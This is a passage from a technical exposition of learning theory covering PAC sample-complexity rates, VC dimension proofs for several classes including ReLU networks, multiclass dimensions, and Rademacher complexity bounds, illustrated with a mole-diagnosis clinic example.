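The equivalence does not hold for every learning problem. For binary classification, most of the proof is already in place. If d is finite, ln Π(2n) is at most d ln(2en/d), which grows more slowly than n, so the VC inequality gives uniform convergence. The error of the predictor ERM returns is then within 2ε of the best predictor's error, so ERM learns the class. The remaining step is to show that no algorithm can learn a class of infinite VC dimension.

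The argument applies the no-free-lunch theorem to a shattered set. Suppose H shatters some set of 2n points, and let D be uniform over them. However the points are labelled, some member of H labels them all correctly. Averaged over all labellings, any algorithm is wrong on half of the points missing from its sample of size n, so its average risk is at least 1/4. For at least one labelling, then, its expected risk over the draw of the sample is at least 1/4. Since the risk never exceeds 1, it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise its expectation would be below 1/7 + (6/7)(1/8) = 1/4.

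Knowing H in advance doesn't help, because H can label these points in every possible way. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put it, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." A class of infinite VC dimension shatters a set of size 2n for every n, so no sample size is enough.

### Rates with and without a perfect predictor

For finite d, a less even distribution on a shattered set shows how many examples any learner needs. Take d shattered points, give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the others. About 8εn of the n examples land on these rare points. If that is less than half of d − 1, the learner has not seen at least half of the rare points and can only guess their labels, so its expected error is about 8ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2ε. To do better, it needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal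 Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the classic lower bounds as (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), for small ε and δ.

In that construction H contains a perfect predictor. When it does not, learning can be much slower. Suppose the label of each shattered point is itself random, 1 with probability slightly above or slightly below one half. To tell which, the learner needs a number of examples at each point proportional to 1/ε², just as it takes about 1/ε² tosses to detect a bias of ε in a coin. Over d points this comes to d/ε². Ignoring constants, the best possible sample sizes are

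(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε with a perfect predictor in H

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² without one

If H contains a perfect predictor, ERM returns a rule with zero training error. A rule with high true risk is unlikely to have zero training error. With a true risk of 1%, it gets all of 1,000 examples right with probability 0.00004. Blumer and colleagues used this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H with zero training error has a true risk of at most (2/n)(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)). For the linear rule, this bound is 0.028 at n = 10,000 and 0.0004 at n = 1,000,000, compared with 0.28 and 0.034 from the VC inequality.

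The slower rate can also occur without label noise. Ben-David and colleagues study the case where each input has one fixed label but no member of H gets all of them right. The rate then depends on the diameter K of H, the largest number of inputs on which two members of H disagree. If K is infinite, the 1/ε² rate remains. If K is finite, a learner that combines ERM with memorising the training labels needs only K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε examples for a fixed δ, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner does better.

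Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how the rate changes between the two extremes. If L* is the true risk of the best predictor in H, their algorithm returns a predictor whose excess risk is at most a constant times

√( L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

and a matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For d = 11, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the expression is 0.014 when L* is 0.12, 0.005 when L* is 0.01 and 0.0014 when L* is zero. But the constant they prove is 7 × 10⁸, so as a guarantee the bound is vacuous until n is in the billions.

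### ERM's extra logarithm

When H contains a perfect predictor, the bound for ERM has a factor of ln(n/d) that the lower bound lacks, and for some classes ERM's true risk does include this factor. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of mole, all benign, and H contains every rule that calls at most ten kinds malignant, then d = 10. After 4,600 examples, about ten kinds have not appeared. The rule that calls exactly those kinds malignant has zero training error, so an ERM procedure may return it, and its true risk is 1%, more than four times d/n. The extra factor arises because the last few kinds take so long to appear.

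Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, point out that in general no learner that always returns a member of H, ERM included, achieves the optimal rate. For decades nobody knew whether any learner could. Hans Simon came close by taking majority votes, and Hanneke then removed the logarithm completely. His algorithm runs ERM on many overlapping parts of the training data (729 of them for 4,096 examples) and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors. The vote can be a rule outside H. Kasper Green Larsen later showed that bagging, the standard method of training each predictor on a random resample of the data, is also optimal.

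A majority vote of three ERM predictors, each trained on a separate third of the sample, is enough to achieve the optimal rate. The vote is wrong on an input only if at least two of the predictors are wrong there. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that the expected probability of such a shared mistake is at most a constant times d/n, which gives the optimal rate for the expected error. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the high-probability version in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

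None of these results yet gives a better guarantee for a real sample. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's constant is 10⁷. Hanneke's is 1,800, so for d = 11 and n = 10,000 his bound is still about 3, compared with 0.028 for the older bound for plain ERM. Hanneke calls finding smaller constants the next step. These constants come from the proofs and may have little to do with how well the voting methods work.

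When no predictor in H is perfect, ERM attains the (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² rate without an extra logarithmic factor. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) describes this rate as optimal even among learners that may return a predictor outside H. ERM is suboptimal only in finer bounds that depend on L*, where Mathiasen and colleagues put the gap at a factor of √ln(1/L*) in the first term and ln(n/d) in the second. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) extends the same sample size to classes whose predictors are undefined on some inputs.

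### The worst distribution and the one at hand

These rates hold for every D, so the least favourable D determines them, and that D can change with the sample size. Take the eleven shattered points again, with ten rare ones of probability p each. A learner that guesses on the rare points it has not seen has an expected error of 5p(1 − p)ⁿ. At n = 1,000 the worst p is about 0.001, which gives an error of 0.0018. At n = 10,000 the error for that p is about 0.0000002, but the worst p is now about 0.0001, with an error of 0.00018. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the error for p = 0.001 by a factor of about 8,000, but reduces the largest error over all values of p only by a factor of about ten.

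Developers normally collect more data from a single source, so they see the learning curve for a fixed D. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, point out that the classical theory bounds only the upper envelope of these curves, and cite experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the worst-case rate. They ask how fast the expected error can fall on each fixed distribution for which H contains predictors with arbitrarily small risk. Apart from trivial classes, there are exactly three possibilities: the error falls exponentially, it falls in proportion to 1/n, or it has no guaranteed rate.

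The VC dimension does not determine which of the three applies. Thresholds on the whole numbers and on the real line both have d = 1. On the whole numbers, the learner can label every possible input correctly once it has seen the nearest possible input on each side of the threshold, and the chance of still missing one of them shrinks exponentially with the sample size. On the real line, a sample of n points always leaves a gap of probability about 1/n around the threshold, and the error can fall no faster than that.

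Even a class of infinite VC dimension can have exponentially fast learning curves. Divide the inputs into groups of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let each predictor answer 1 only on some subset of a single group. The class shatters every group, so no sample size works for all distributions, and the class is unlearnable by the fundamental theorem. But a single example labelled 1 identifies the group and leaves only finitely many predictors, so for any fixed D the error falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on D.

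ERM is less reliable by this standard. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) found a fourth possible rate for it, ln(n)/n. Bousquet and colleagues give classes where exponential rates are possible but some ERM rules learn arbitrarily slowly. The worst case can also arise without changing the distribution with n. Antos and Lugosi showed in 1998 that for every d there is a class on which any learner has, for some fixed distribution, an error of at least about d/(2n) for infinitely many n.

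Rates for a fixed distribution D involve constants that depend on D, which the clinic does not know. These rates can explain why a learning curve falls quickly, but the clinic cannot use them to judge how far to trust a training error measured on 10,000 photographs. It can use the VC inequality for this, although the inequality must also cover distributions that the clinic will never meet.

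## Finding the VC dimension of a given class

To use the VC inequality, the clinic needs a value of d for its class of rules. Proving that a class H has VC dimension d takes two steps:

1. Show that H shatters some set of d points. One well-chosen set is enough.
2. Show that H shatters no set of d + 1 points, wherever they lie.

Step 2 also rules out larger sets, because a class that shatters a set shatters every subset of it. It is usually the harder step, as the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes. The usual mistake is to show only that one set of d + 1 points cannot be shattered. Suppose the clinic plots each mole's diameter against its darkness and draws a straight line, calling every mole on one side malignant. If three moles lie on one line in the plot, no such rule can label the outer two malignant and the middle one benign. But the VC dimension is at least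 3, not 2, because these rules shatter any three moles that form a triangle.

### Thresholds, intervals, rectangles and half-spaces

Diameter thresholds have d = 1, as shown earlier. An interval rule calls a mole malignant when its diameter lies between two limits. Given two moles of different diameters, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone, so d is at least 2. With three moles, any interval that contains the smallest and the largest also contains the middle one, so the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible and d = 2. An interval picks out a run of neighbouring moles or the empty set, and n moles of different diameters have n(n + 1)/2 non-empty runs. Including the empty set, the total is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + C(n, 2), so intervals reach the limit in Sauer's lemma.

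A rectangle rule calls a mole malignant when its diameter and its darkness both lie within limits. Rectangles shatter four moles placed in a diamond pattern on the plot, because the smallest rectangle around any subset leaves out the others. In any set of five moles, one leftmost, one rightmost, one highest and one lowest mole make up at most four different moles, so at least one is left over. Every rectangle that contains these extreme moles also contains the leftover one, so no rectangle labels the extreme moles 1 and the leftover mole 0. Therefore d = 4. With k measurements instead of two, the same argument gives d = 2k.

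The clinic's linear rule multiplies k measurements by weights, adds a constant and returns 1 if the total is positive. Each such rule cuts the k-dimensional space of measurements into two half-spaces. The class of these rules has VC dimension k + 1, which gives the earlier figure of 11 for ten measurements.

To shatter k + 1 points, take the origin and the k points that have one measurement equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Let y₀ be the desired label for the origin and y₁, …, y_k the desired labels for the others, each +1 or −1. Set the i-th weight to yᵢ and the constant to y₀/2. The score is then y₀/2 at the origin, which has the sign of y₀, and yᵢ + y₀/2 at the i-th point, which has the sign of yᵢ because yᵢ has magnitude 1 and y₀/2 has magnitude 1/2.

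Step 2 uses Radon's theorem, which states that any k + 2 points in k dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points. To find the split, look for numbers α₁, …, α_{k+2}, not all zero, with

α₁x₁ + … + α_{k+2}x_{k+2} = 0 and α₁ + … + α_{k+2} = 0

The left-hand condition gives k linear equations, one per measurement, and the other condition adds one more. These k + 1 equations have k + 2 unknowns, so a non-zero solution exists. The α's sum to zero, so some are positive and some negative. The points with positive α form one group, and the rest form the other. If we move the negative terms of the left-hand condition to the other side and divide both sides by the sum of the positive α's, we get a weighted average of the first group that equals a weighted average of the second. For the corners of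 a unit square, α = 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and α = −1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both averages are the centre of the square.

Suppose a linear rule labelled the positive group 1 and the other group 0. The score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. The shared point is a weighted average of each group, so its score would have to be both positive and at most zero, which is impossible. Therefore no linear rule produces this labelling, and no set of k + 2 points can be shattered.

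The half-space result also covers some curved boundaries. If the score is a weighted sum of r fixed functions of the input, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, the values of those functions can be treated as r new measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state that such a class has VC dimension r. Quadratic rules on ten measurements have one constant, ten linear terms and 55 squares and products, so their VC dimension is 66.

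### One parameter, infinite VC dimension

In all of these cases d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. A threshold written as the sum of 1,000 parameters is still a threshold, so d = 1. The rule sign(sin(ωx)) has only one parameter, ω, but its VC dimension is infinite.

Take the three points 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. For each one, let b be 0 if its desired label is + and 1 if it is −, and set

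ω = π(1 + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃)

The eight possible choices of b₁, b₂ and b₃ produce all eight labellings:

| ω | Sign at 1/2 | Sign at 1/4 | Sign at 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | + | + | + |
| 3π | − | + | + |
| 5π | + | − | + |
| 7π | − | − | + |
| 9π | + | + | − |
| 11π | − | + | − |
| 13π | + | − | − |
| 15π | − | − | − |

For example, at ω = 11π the angle ωx is 5.5π at the first point, 2.75π at the second and 1.375π at the third. The sine repeats every 2π, so these are equivalent to 1.5π, 0.75π and 1.375π. The sine is positive between 0 and π and negative between π and 2π, so the signs are −, +, −.

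The construction works for any number of points 1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2ⁿ, with ω = π(1 + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2ⁿbₙ). At the j-th point, the terms for later points contribute whole multiples of 2π, which don't affect the sine. The j-th term contributes πb_j. The 1 and the terms for earlier points together contribute an amount strictly between 0 and π, which is too little to change the sign. So ω encodes the n labels as binary digits, and the sign of the sine at the j-th point gives b_j.

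This class also shows that a single unshattered set can be misleading. No ω gives the labels +, +, −, + to four equally spaced points x, 2x, 3x and 4x. Let θ = ωx. If the sine is positive at θ and 2θ, then θ lies between 0 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π. If it is also positive at 4θ, then θ must lie below π/4, so 3θ lies between 0 and 3π/4, where the sine is positive too. Testing only equally spaced points would therefore lead one to conclude, wrongly, that d is at most 3.

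On a computer, ω can take only finitely many values, so the class has finite VC dimension. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d different predictors, so a finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|. If ω is a 32-bit number, the VC dimension is at most 32.

### Rules computed from polynomials

When there is no simple geometric argument, the growth function can be used for step 2. If H produces fewer than 2ⁿ labellings on every set of n points, then d is less than n. Suppose the clinic calls a mole malignant only when three linear rules, each using ten measurements, all return 1. The labels from the three rules determine the final label, so the number of labellings is at most the cube of the number for one linear rule. For 210 moles, Sauer's lemma limits that cube to about 2¹⁸⁸, which is less than 2²¹⁰, so d is less than 210.

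Counting labellings also works for scores that are polynomials in the parameters. With one parameter and n fixed inputs, the score on each input is a polynomial of some degree r, which has at most r roots unless it is zero everywhere. Together the n scores have at most nr roots, which cut the line of parameter values into at most nr + 1 intervals, and no label changes within an interval. The roots themselves can add at most nr more labellings, so there are at most 2nr + 1 in total, far fewer than 2ⁿ when n is large. The argument fails for sin(ωx) because, as a function of ω, it has infinitely many roots.

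With W parameters, the points where the scores are zero form surfaces that divide the space of parameter values into regions. A bound that goes back to Hugh Warren in 1968 limits the number of sign patterns to 2(2enr/W)^W when n is at least W. Like Sauer's bound, it grows only as a power of n. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum used this kind of counting in 1995 for any rule that combines s polynomial inequalities of degree at most r by "and", "or" and "not". They showed that

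d ≤ 2W log₂(8ers)

The formula is easy to apply but can be loose. For rectangles, which have four parameters and four inequalities of degree 1, it gives a bound of 51, but the VC dimension is 4.

### Neural networks and what depth adds

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. W is the total number of weights and constants, and L is the number of layers.

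The output of a ReLU network is not a polynomial in its weights, but it becomes one if we fix which units are on. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use this to count labellings layer by layer. On each of n fixed examples, the input to a first-layer unit is linear in its weights, so Warren's bound limits the number of on–off patterns in that layer. Each pattern corresponds to a region of weight space where the inputs to the second layer are polynomials of degree 2 in the weights of both layers. Warren's bound then limits how many smaller regions the second layer's patterns divide it into. The same step is repeated up to the output, with the degree rising by one at each layer, and the product of all the counts bounds the growth function.

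The weights of the first layer appear in the polynomials of every later layer, so they add to the exponent L times. The total exponent is as large as WL when most of the weights are near the input, so d is at most a constant times WL log W. If the units output only 0 or 1, then once their pattern is fixed, the inputs to the next layer's units depend only on the next layer's own weights. Each weight then counts once, and d is at most of order W log W at any depth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also derives this bound layer by layer.

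A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units each and a single output has W = 231 parameters. The explicit version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues gives d ≤ 6,393 with ReLU units and d ≤ 2,453 with units that output 0 or 1.

Bartlett and colleagues also constructed ReLU networks that nearly reach the upper bound, by storing labels in the binary digits of the weights. Suppose 1,000 patients have ten moles each, and the network's input identifies one patient and one mole. For each patient, a single weight holds the ten labels as digits, so labels beginning 1, 0, 1 become 0.101… in binary. The first layer selects the patient's weight. Later layers extract the digits one at a time, and the network outputs the digit for the given mole. By their formulas, 1,322 weights in 53 layers are enough. The digits can be set to anything, so this network shatters all 10,000 inputs, more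 than seven per weight.

Depth helps here because each further group of layers recovers another digit from the same weights. Width helps too, because a wider layer can read several digits at once. Reading two at a time cuts the network to 28 layers, with 1,332 weights. Choosing the number of digits well gives a VC dimension of at least a constant times WL log(W/L). The largest VC dimension that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers can have therefore satisfies

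c · WL log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · WL log W

for some constants c and C. The two sides agree up to a constant factor unless L is nearly as large as W. Because d can exceed W, the VC inequality is typically vacuous for overparameterised networks.

A class has VC dimension at least n if it shatters even one set of n points. Deep networks can shatter almost as many points as their VC dimension even when the points are arbitrary, provided they are not too close together. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) gives a construction that fits any labelling of roughly (width × depth)² such points. At a fixed width, doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of weights but quadruples the number of points.

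Less is settled for other activation functions. For piecewise polynomial activations of degree 2 or more, the best upper bound in terms of W and L is of order WL² + WL log W, while the lower bound is the same as for ReLU. Bartlett and colleagues proved that extracting digits cannot close this gap. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) collects results for smooth activations, including an upper bound of order W²U² for sigmoid networks with U units. It also lists sign(sin(ax)) as having infinite VC dimension, which shows that smoothness alone does not keep d finite.

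### Real-valued outputs

VC dimension applies only to predictors with two possible outputs. For a class of real-valued functions, such as estimates of birth weight, we use the pseudo-dimension instead. It is the largest n for which there are inputs x₁, …, xₙ and levels t₁, …, tₙ such that, for every subset of the inputs, some function f in the class has f(xᵢ) > tᵢ at exactly the inputs in that subset. Linear functions of k measurements plus a constant have pseudo-dimension k + 1, the same as the VC dimension of half-spaces.

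The pseudo-dimension reduces to a VC dimension if we treat the level t as an extra input and ask whether f(x) − t is positive. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) explains that the pseudo-dimension of a neural network is therefore at most the VC dimension of a network with one more input and one more weight. The VC dimension formulas for networks thus apply to the pseudo-dimension almost unchanged.

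The pseudo-dimension counts a function as above a level no matter how small the margin. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a mole is malignant, and the estimate can be any function of diameter that never decreases. Any n moles with different diameters can be given levels that rise with diameter. A function can then pass slightly above or below each level, in any combination, without ever decreasing. This works for every n, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

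The fat-shattering dimension ignores such tiny differences. At a scale γ > 0, the definition requires f(xᵢ) ≥ tᵢ + γ at the inputs marked "above" and f(xᵢ) ≤ tᵢ − γ at the others. Suppose a labelling marks one mole "above" and the next larger mole "not above". Because the estimates are non-decreasing, the larger mole's level must be at least 2γ higher. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at most 1/(2γ) moles can be shattered. The dimension is 5 at γ = 0.1 and 10 at γ = 0.05. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that this dimension characterises learnability for some regression problems.

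### More than two labels

If the clinic sorts moles into several diagnoses, shattering needs a new definition, since the class might produce many labellings without producing all of them. The Natarajan dimension, which Balas Natarajan introduced in the late 1980s, is the largest n for which we can choose n inputs, and two different labels for each, so that the class produces all 2ⁿ ways of giving each input one of its two labels. With only two labels, it equals the VC dimension. A linear rule might use ten measurements to compute a score for each of five diagnoses, then pick the diagnosis with the highest score. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's bounds put the Natarajan dimension of the class of such rules between 36 and 50.

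Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed a weaker requirement in 2014. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension is the largest n for which the class can produce, on some n inputs, a finite, non-empty set of labellings such that, for every labelling in the set and every input, the set contains another labelling that differs only at that input. Any set of labellings that meets the Natarajan requirement also meets this one, so the Natarajan dimension is at most the DS dimension.

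The two dimensions differ for the following six labellings of two moles. The labellings correspond to the sides of a hexagon, and the example comes from *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022).

| First mole | Second mole |
|---|---|
| benign | benign |
| melanoma | benign |
| melanoma | melanoma |
| carcinoma | melanoma |
| carcinoma | carcinoma |
| benign | carcinoma |

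Each row differs from the row above it only in the diagnosis of one mole, and from the row below it only in the diagnosis of the other, counting the first row as the one below the last. So a class that produces exactly these labellings has DS dimension 2. Natarajan dimension 2 would require two diagnoses of the first mole that can each occur with the same two diagnoses of the second. Any two diagnoses of the first mole share only one diagnosis of the second, so the Natarajan dimension is 1.

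For a fixed number of labels, a class is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite. This can fail when the number of labels is unlimited. Brukhim and colleagues constructed a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension, which no algorithm can learn. They also proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, although ERM may fail on a learnable class.

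The Natarajan dimension still affects how much data a learner needs. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, showed that it sets the leading term, of order 1/ε², when no predictor in the class is perfect. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, then extended the binary rate that depends on L*, the true risk of the best predictor in the class. Writing d_N for the Natarajan dimension and d_DS for the DS dimension, they proved that the best possible guarantee on the excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors,

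√( L* d_N / n ) + d_DS / n

When there are only two labels, both dimensions equal d.

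## Bounding a class by its fit to random signs: Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit labels chosen by coin toss. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the inputs that the clinic actually sees. Vladimir Koltchinskii and several others proposed it as a measure of complexity around 2001, and Bartlett and Mendelson derived general risk bounds from it in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002).

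### Fitting coin tosses

Write the labels as +1 for malignant and −1 for benign. For each of the n examples z₁, …, zₙ in the sample S, toss a fair coin to get a sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. Such a sign is called a Rademacher variable. For a class F of real-valued functions, the empirical Rademacher complexity is

Rad_S(F) = E_σ [ max over f in F of (1/n)(σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)) ]

where E_σ is the average over the tosses with the sample held fixed. (If an infinite class has no maximum, the least upper bound takes its place.) The expected Rademacher complexity Rad(F) is the average of Rad_S(F) over samples of n draws from D.

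A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class of rules with outputs +1 and −1 has complexity 1 if it shatters the sample, because some rule then matches every toss. Diameter thresholds lie in between. On two moles, listed with the smaller one first, they produce the labellings −−, −+ and ++. Three of the four results of two tosses match one of these exactly, which gives a correlation of 1. For the result +−, a threshold can match at most one toss, which gives a correlation of 0. The average is 0.75. For n moles with different diameters, the complexity is 2/n times the expected highest point of a random walk of n steps, or about 1.6/√n, which is 0.016 at n = 10,000.

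A rule that disagrees with a fraction e of the tosses has a correlation of 1 − 2e with them. So the best threshold disagrees with about 49.2% of 10,000 tosses on average.

To bound the gap between training error and true risk, we need the complexity of the losses. Let F now be the loss class, which contains, for each h in H, the function that gives the loss of h on an example. The 0–1 loss equals (1 − y h(x))/2. The constant averages out, and −σᵢyᵢ is as fair a coin as σᵢ, so the loss class has exactly half the complexity of H. If e is the lowest error that any rule in H achieves on coin-toss labels, then

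Rad_S(F) = ½ Rad_S(H) = ½ − E_σ[e]

Rad(F) measures the risk of overfitting. When the labels are coin flips, every rule has a true risk of ½, so any training error below ½ is due to overfitting. The largest gap in the class between true risk and training error is then ½ − e, and its expected value is Rad(F). By the theorem below, the expected largest gap on the clinic's real labels is at most 2 Rad(F).

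### From coin tosses to a guarantee

Write G for the largest value of L(h) − L̂(h) over H. The proof starts with the same second sample S′ and random swaps as the proof of the VC inequality. Writing ℓᵢ(h) and ℓ′ᵢ(h) for the losses of h on the i-th examples of S and S′, we get

E[G] ≤ E[ max over h of L̂′(h) − L̂(h) ]

= E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ(ℓ′ᵢ(h) − ℓᵢ(h)) ]

≤ 2 Rad(F)

The first line holds because L(h) is the average of L̂′(h) over S′, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum. The second line follows from the random swaps. The third line holds because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, and −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ, so each of the two parts equals Rad(F). This argument is called symmetrisation. At this point the VC proof takes a union bound over labellings, but here we keep the average over the signs.

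So far the result concerns only the average of G. McDiarmid's inequality extends it to a single sample. It says that if a quantity depends on n independent draws, and replacing one draw changes it by at most c, then the quantity exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)). Replacing one example changes every training error by at most 1/n, so G also changes by at most 1/n. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

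L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2 Rad(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For the diameter thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.016 + 0.012 = 0.028, compared with 0.107 from the VC inequality.

The clinic cannot compute Rad(F) without knowing D, but it can compute Rad_S(F), which also changes by at most 1/n when one example changes. The derivation in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) applies McDiarmid's inequality to each quantity, with half of δ for each, and obtains

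L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2 Rad_S(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The price of using the sample is small. The last term is 0.041 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, instead of 0.012.

### Finite sets: Massart's lemma

Suppose the functions in F produce only N different lists of values on the sample. Treat each list a = (a₁, …, aₙ) as a vector, and let r be the greatest length of any of them. Massart's lemma states that

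Rad_S(F) ≤ r √(2 ln N) / n

To prove it, let M be the largest value of σ₁a₁ + … + σₙaₙ over the N vectors, and let λ > 0. The exponential function is convex, so exp(λE[M]) is at most E[exp(λM)], which is at most the sum of E[exp(λ(σ₁a₁ + … + σₙaₙ))] over all N vectors. For one vector, this expectation is the product of the terms cosh(λaᵢ), and cosh(x) is at most exp(x²/2), so the product is at most exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/r, where it equals r√(2 ln N), and dividing by n gives the lemma.

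A list of n labels, each +1 or −1, has length √n. Combining the lemma with Sauer's lemma therefore gives

2 Rad(F) = Rad(H) ≤ √( 2d ln(en/d) / n )

For the clinic's linear rule with d = 11 and n = 10,000, this is 0.13. Adding the McDiarmid term gives a margin of 0.14, about half the 0.28 from the VC inequality.

Massart's lemma treats the N vectors as unrelated, as the union bound does. For thresholds on 10,000 moles, it bounds the complexity by 0.043, although the true value is 0.016. For a finite class, the union bound is better. For a million rules, Massart's lemma gives a margin of 0.065, while Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gives 0.029, because symmetrisation introduces a factor of 2.

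### Lipschitz losses: the contraction lemma

Many learning procedures compute a real-valued score f(x) and then apply a loss to it. A function φ is Λ-Lipschitz if φ(u) and φ(v) never differ by more than Λ|u − v|. By the contraction lemma, if the loss on each example is a Λ-Lipschitz function of the score, the complexity of the loss class is at most Λ times the complexity of the class of scores.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove it one example at a time. Hold every toss except the last fixed, and write U(f) for the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the last toss gives half of the maximum, over all pairs of functions f and g, of

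U(f) + U(g) + φ(f(xₙ)) − φ(g(xₙ))

The difference between the two values of φ is at most Λ|f(xₙ) − g(xₙ)|. Exchanging f and g leaves U(f) + U(g) unchanged, so the maximum is the same without the absolute value signs. The resulting bound is the average, over the last toss, of the maximum of U(f) + σₙΛf(xₙ). This replaces φ by multiplication by Λ in the last term, and the same step works for each of the other terms.

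Textbooks give this lemma with different constants. Bartlett and Mendelson include an absolute value and a factor of 2 in their definition of the complexity, and they use a contraction inequality by Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand that has another factor of 2. *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Ron Meir and Tong Zhang later dropped the factor in the inequality. Anyone who combines results from different papers has to check which definition each one uses.

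The 0–1 loss is not Lipschitz in the score, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the score changes sign. The lemma is therefore useful for classification only with a Lipschitz substitute loss.

### Linear scores of bounded norm

Let the score be a weighted sum of the measurements, f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length (norm) at most B and every input x has length at most R. For given tosses, the best w points in the direction of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, so the maximum equals B/n times the length of that sum. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square gives the terms ‖xᵢ‖² and cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), and the cross terms average to zero because the tosses are independent. What remains is

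Rad_S ≤ (B/n) √( ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖² ) ≤ BR/√n

The bound does not depend on the number of measurements k. It also holds for kernel methods. A kernel is a similarity score K(x, x′) that equals the inner product of x and x′ after some fixed mapping into a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The sum of the ‖xᵢ‖² in the bound becomes the sum of the K(xᵢ, xᵢ). For the common Gaussian kernel, every K(x, x) is 1, so the complexity is at most B/√n.

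R can still depend on the dimension, however. Bubeck's lecture notes *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* point out that practitioners often scale each measurement separately to lie between −1 and 1, in which case R can be as large as √k. Suppose the inputs are news articles, with one measurement for each of 100,000 words, equal to 1 if the word occurs and 0 otherwise. R could be as large as 316, but an article with 100 different words has length 10. With B = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.1 if R is 10 and 3.2 if R is 316.

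Another option is to limit the sum of the absolute values of the weights to W instead. A linear function on this set is largest at a corner, where a single weight is W or −W and all others are zero. That leaves 2k candidates, and Massart's lemma gives

Rad_S ≤ XW √( 2 ln(2k) / n )

where X is the largest size of any single measurement. With X = W = 1 and 100,000 words, this is 0.049, whether or not the articles are short. This class is smaller than the one with B = 1, though, and suits problems where only a few words matter.

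Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008), in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derive both results from a single theorem about constraints on w. They also find that these complexities match the best known upper bounds on how far an online learner, which updates its weights after each example, can fall behind the best fixed w.

### The margin bound

A limit on the norm of w does not by itself restrict the predicted labels, because halving w leaves the sign of every score unchanged. The limit matters only relative to the size of the scores. The margin of a predictor f on an example (x, y) is y f(x), which is positive when the predicted label is correct and large when the score is far from zero on the correct side.

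Choose a margin γ > 0 before seeing the data. The ramp loss is 1 when y f(x) is at most 0, falls in a straight line to 0 as y f(x) rises to γ, and is 0 beyond. It is never below the 0–1 loss, so the expected ramp loss is at least the true risk. It is also never above 1 and is (1/γ)-Lipschitz, so the contraction lemma applies. Write L̂_γ for the share of training examples with a margin below γ, which is at least the average ramp loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w with norm at most B satisfies

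L ≤ L̂_γ + 2BR/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

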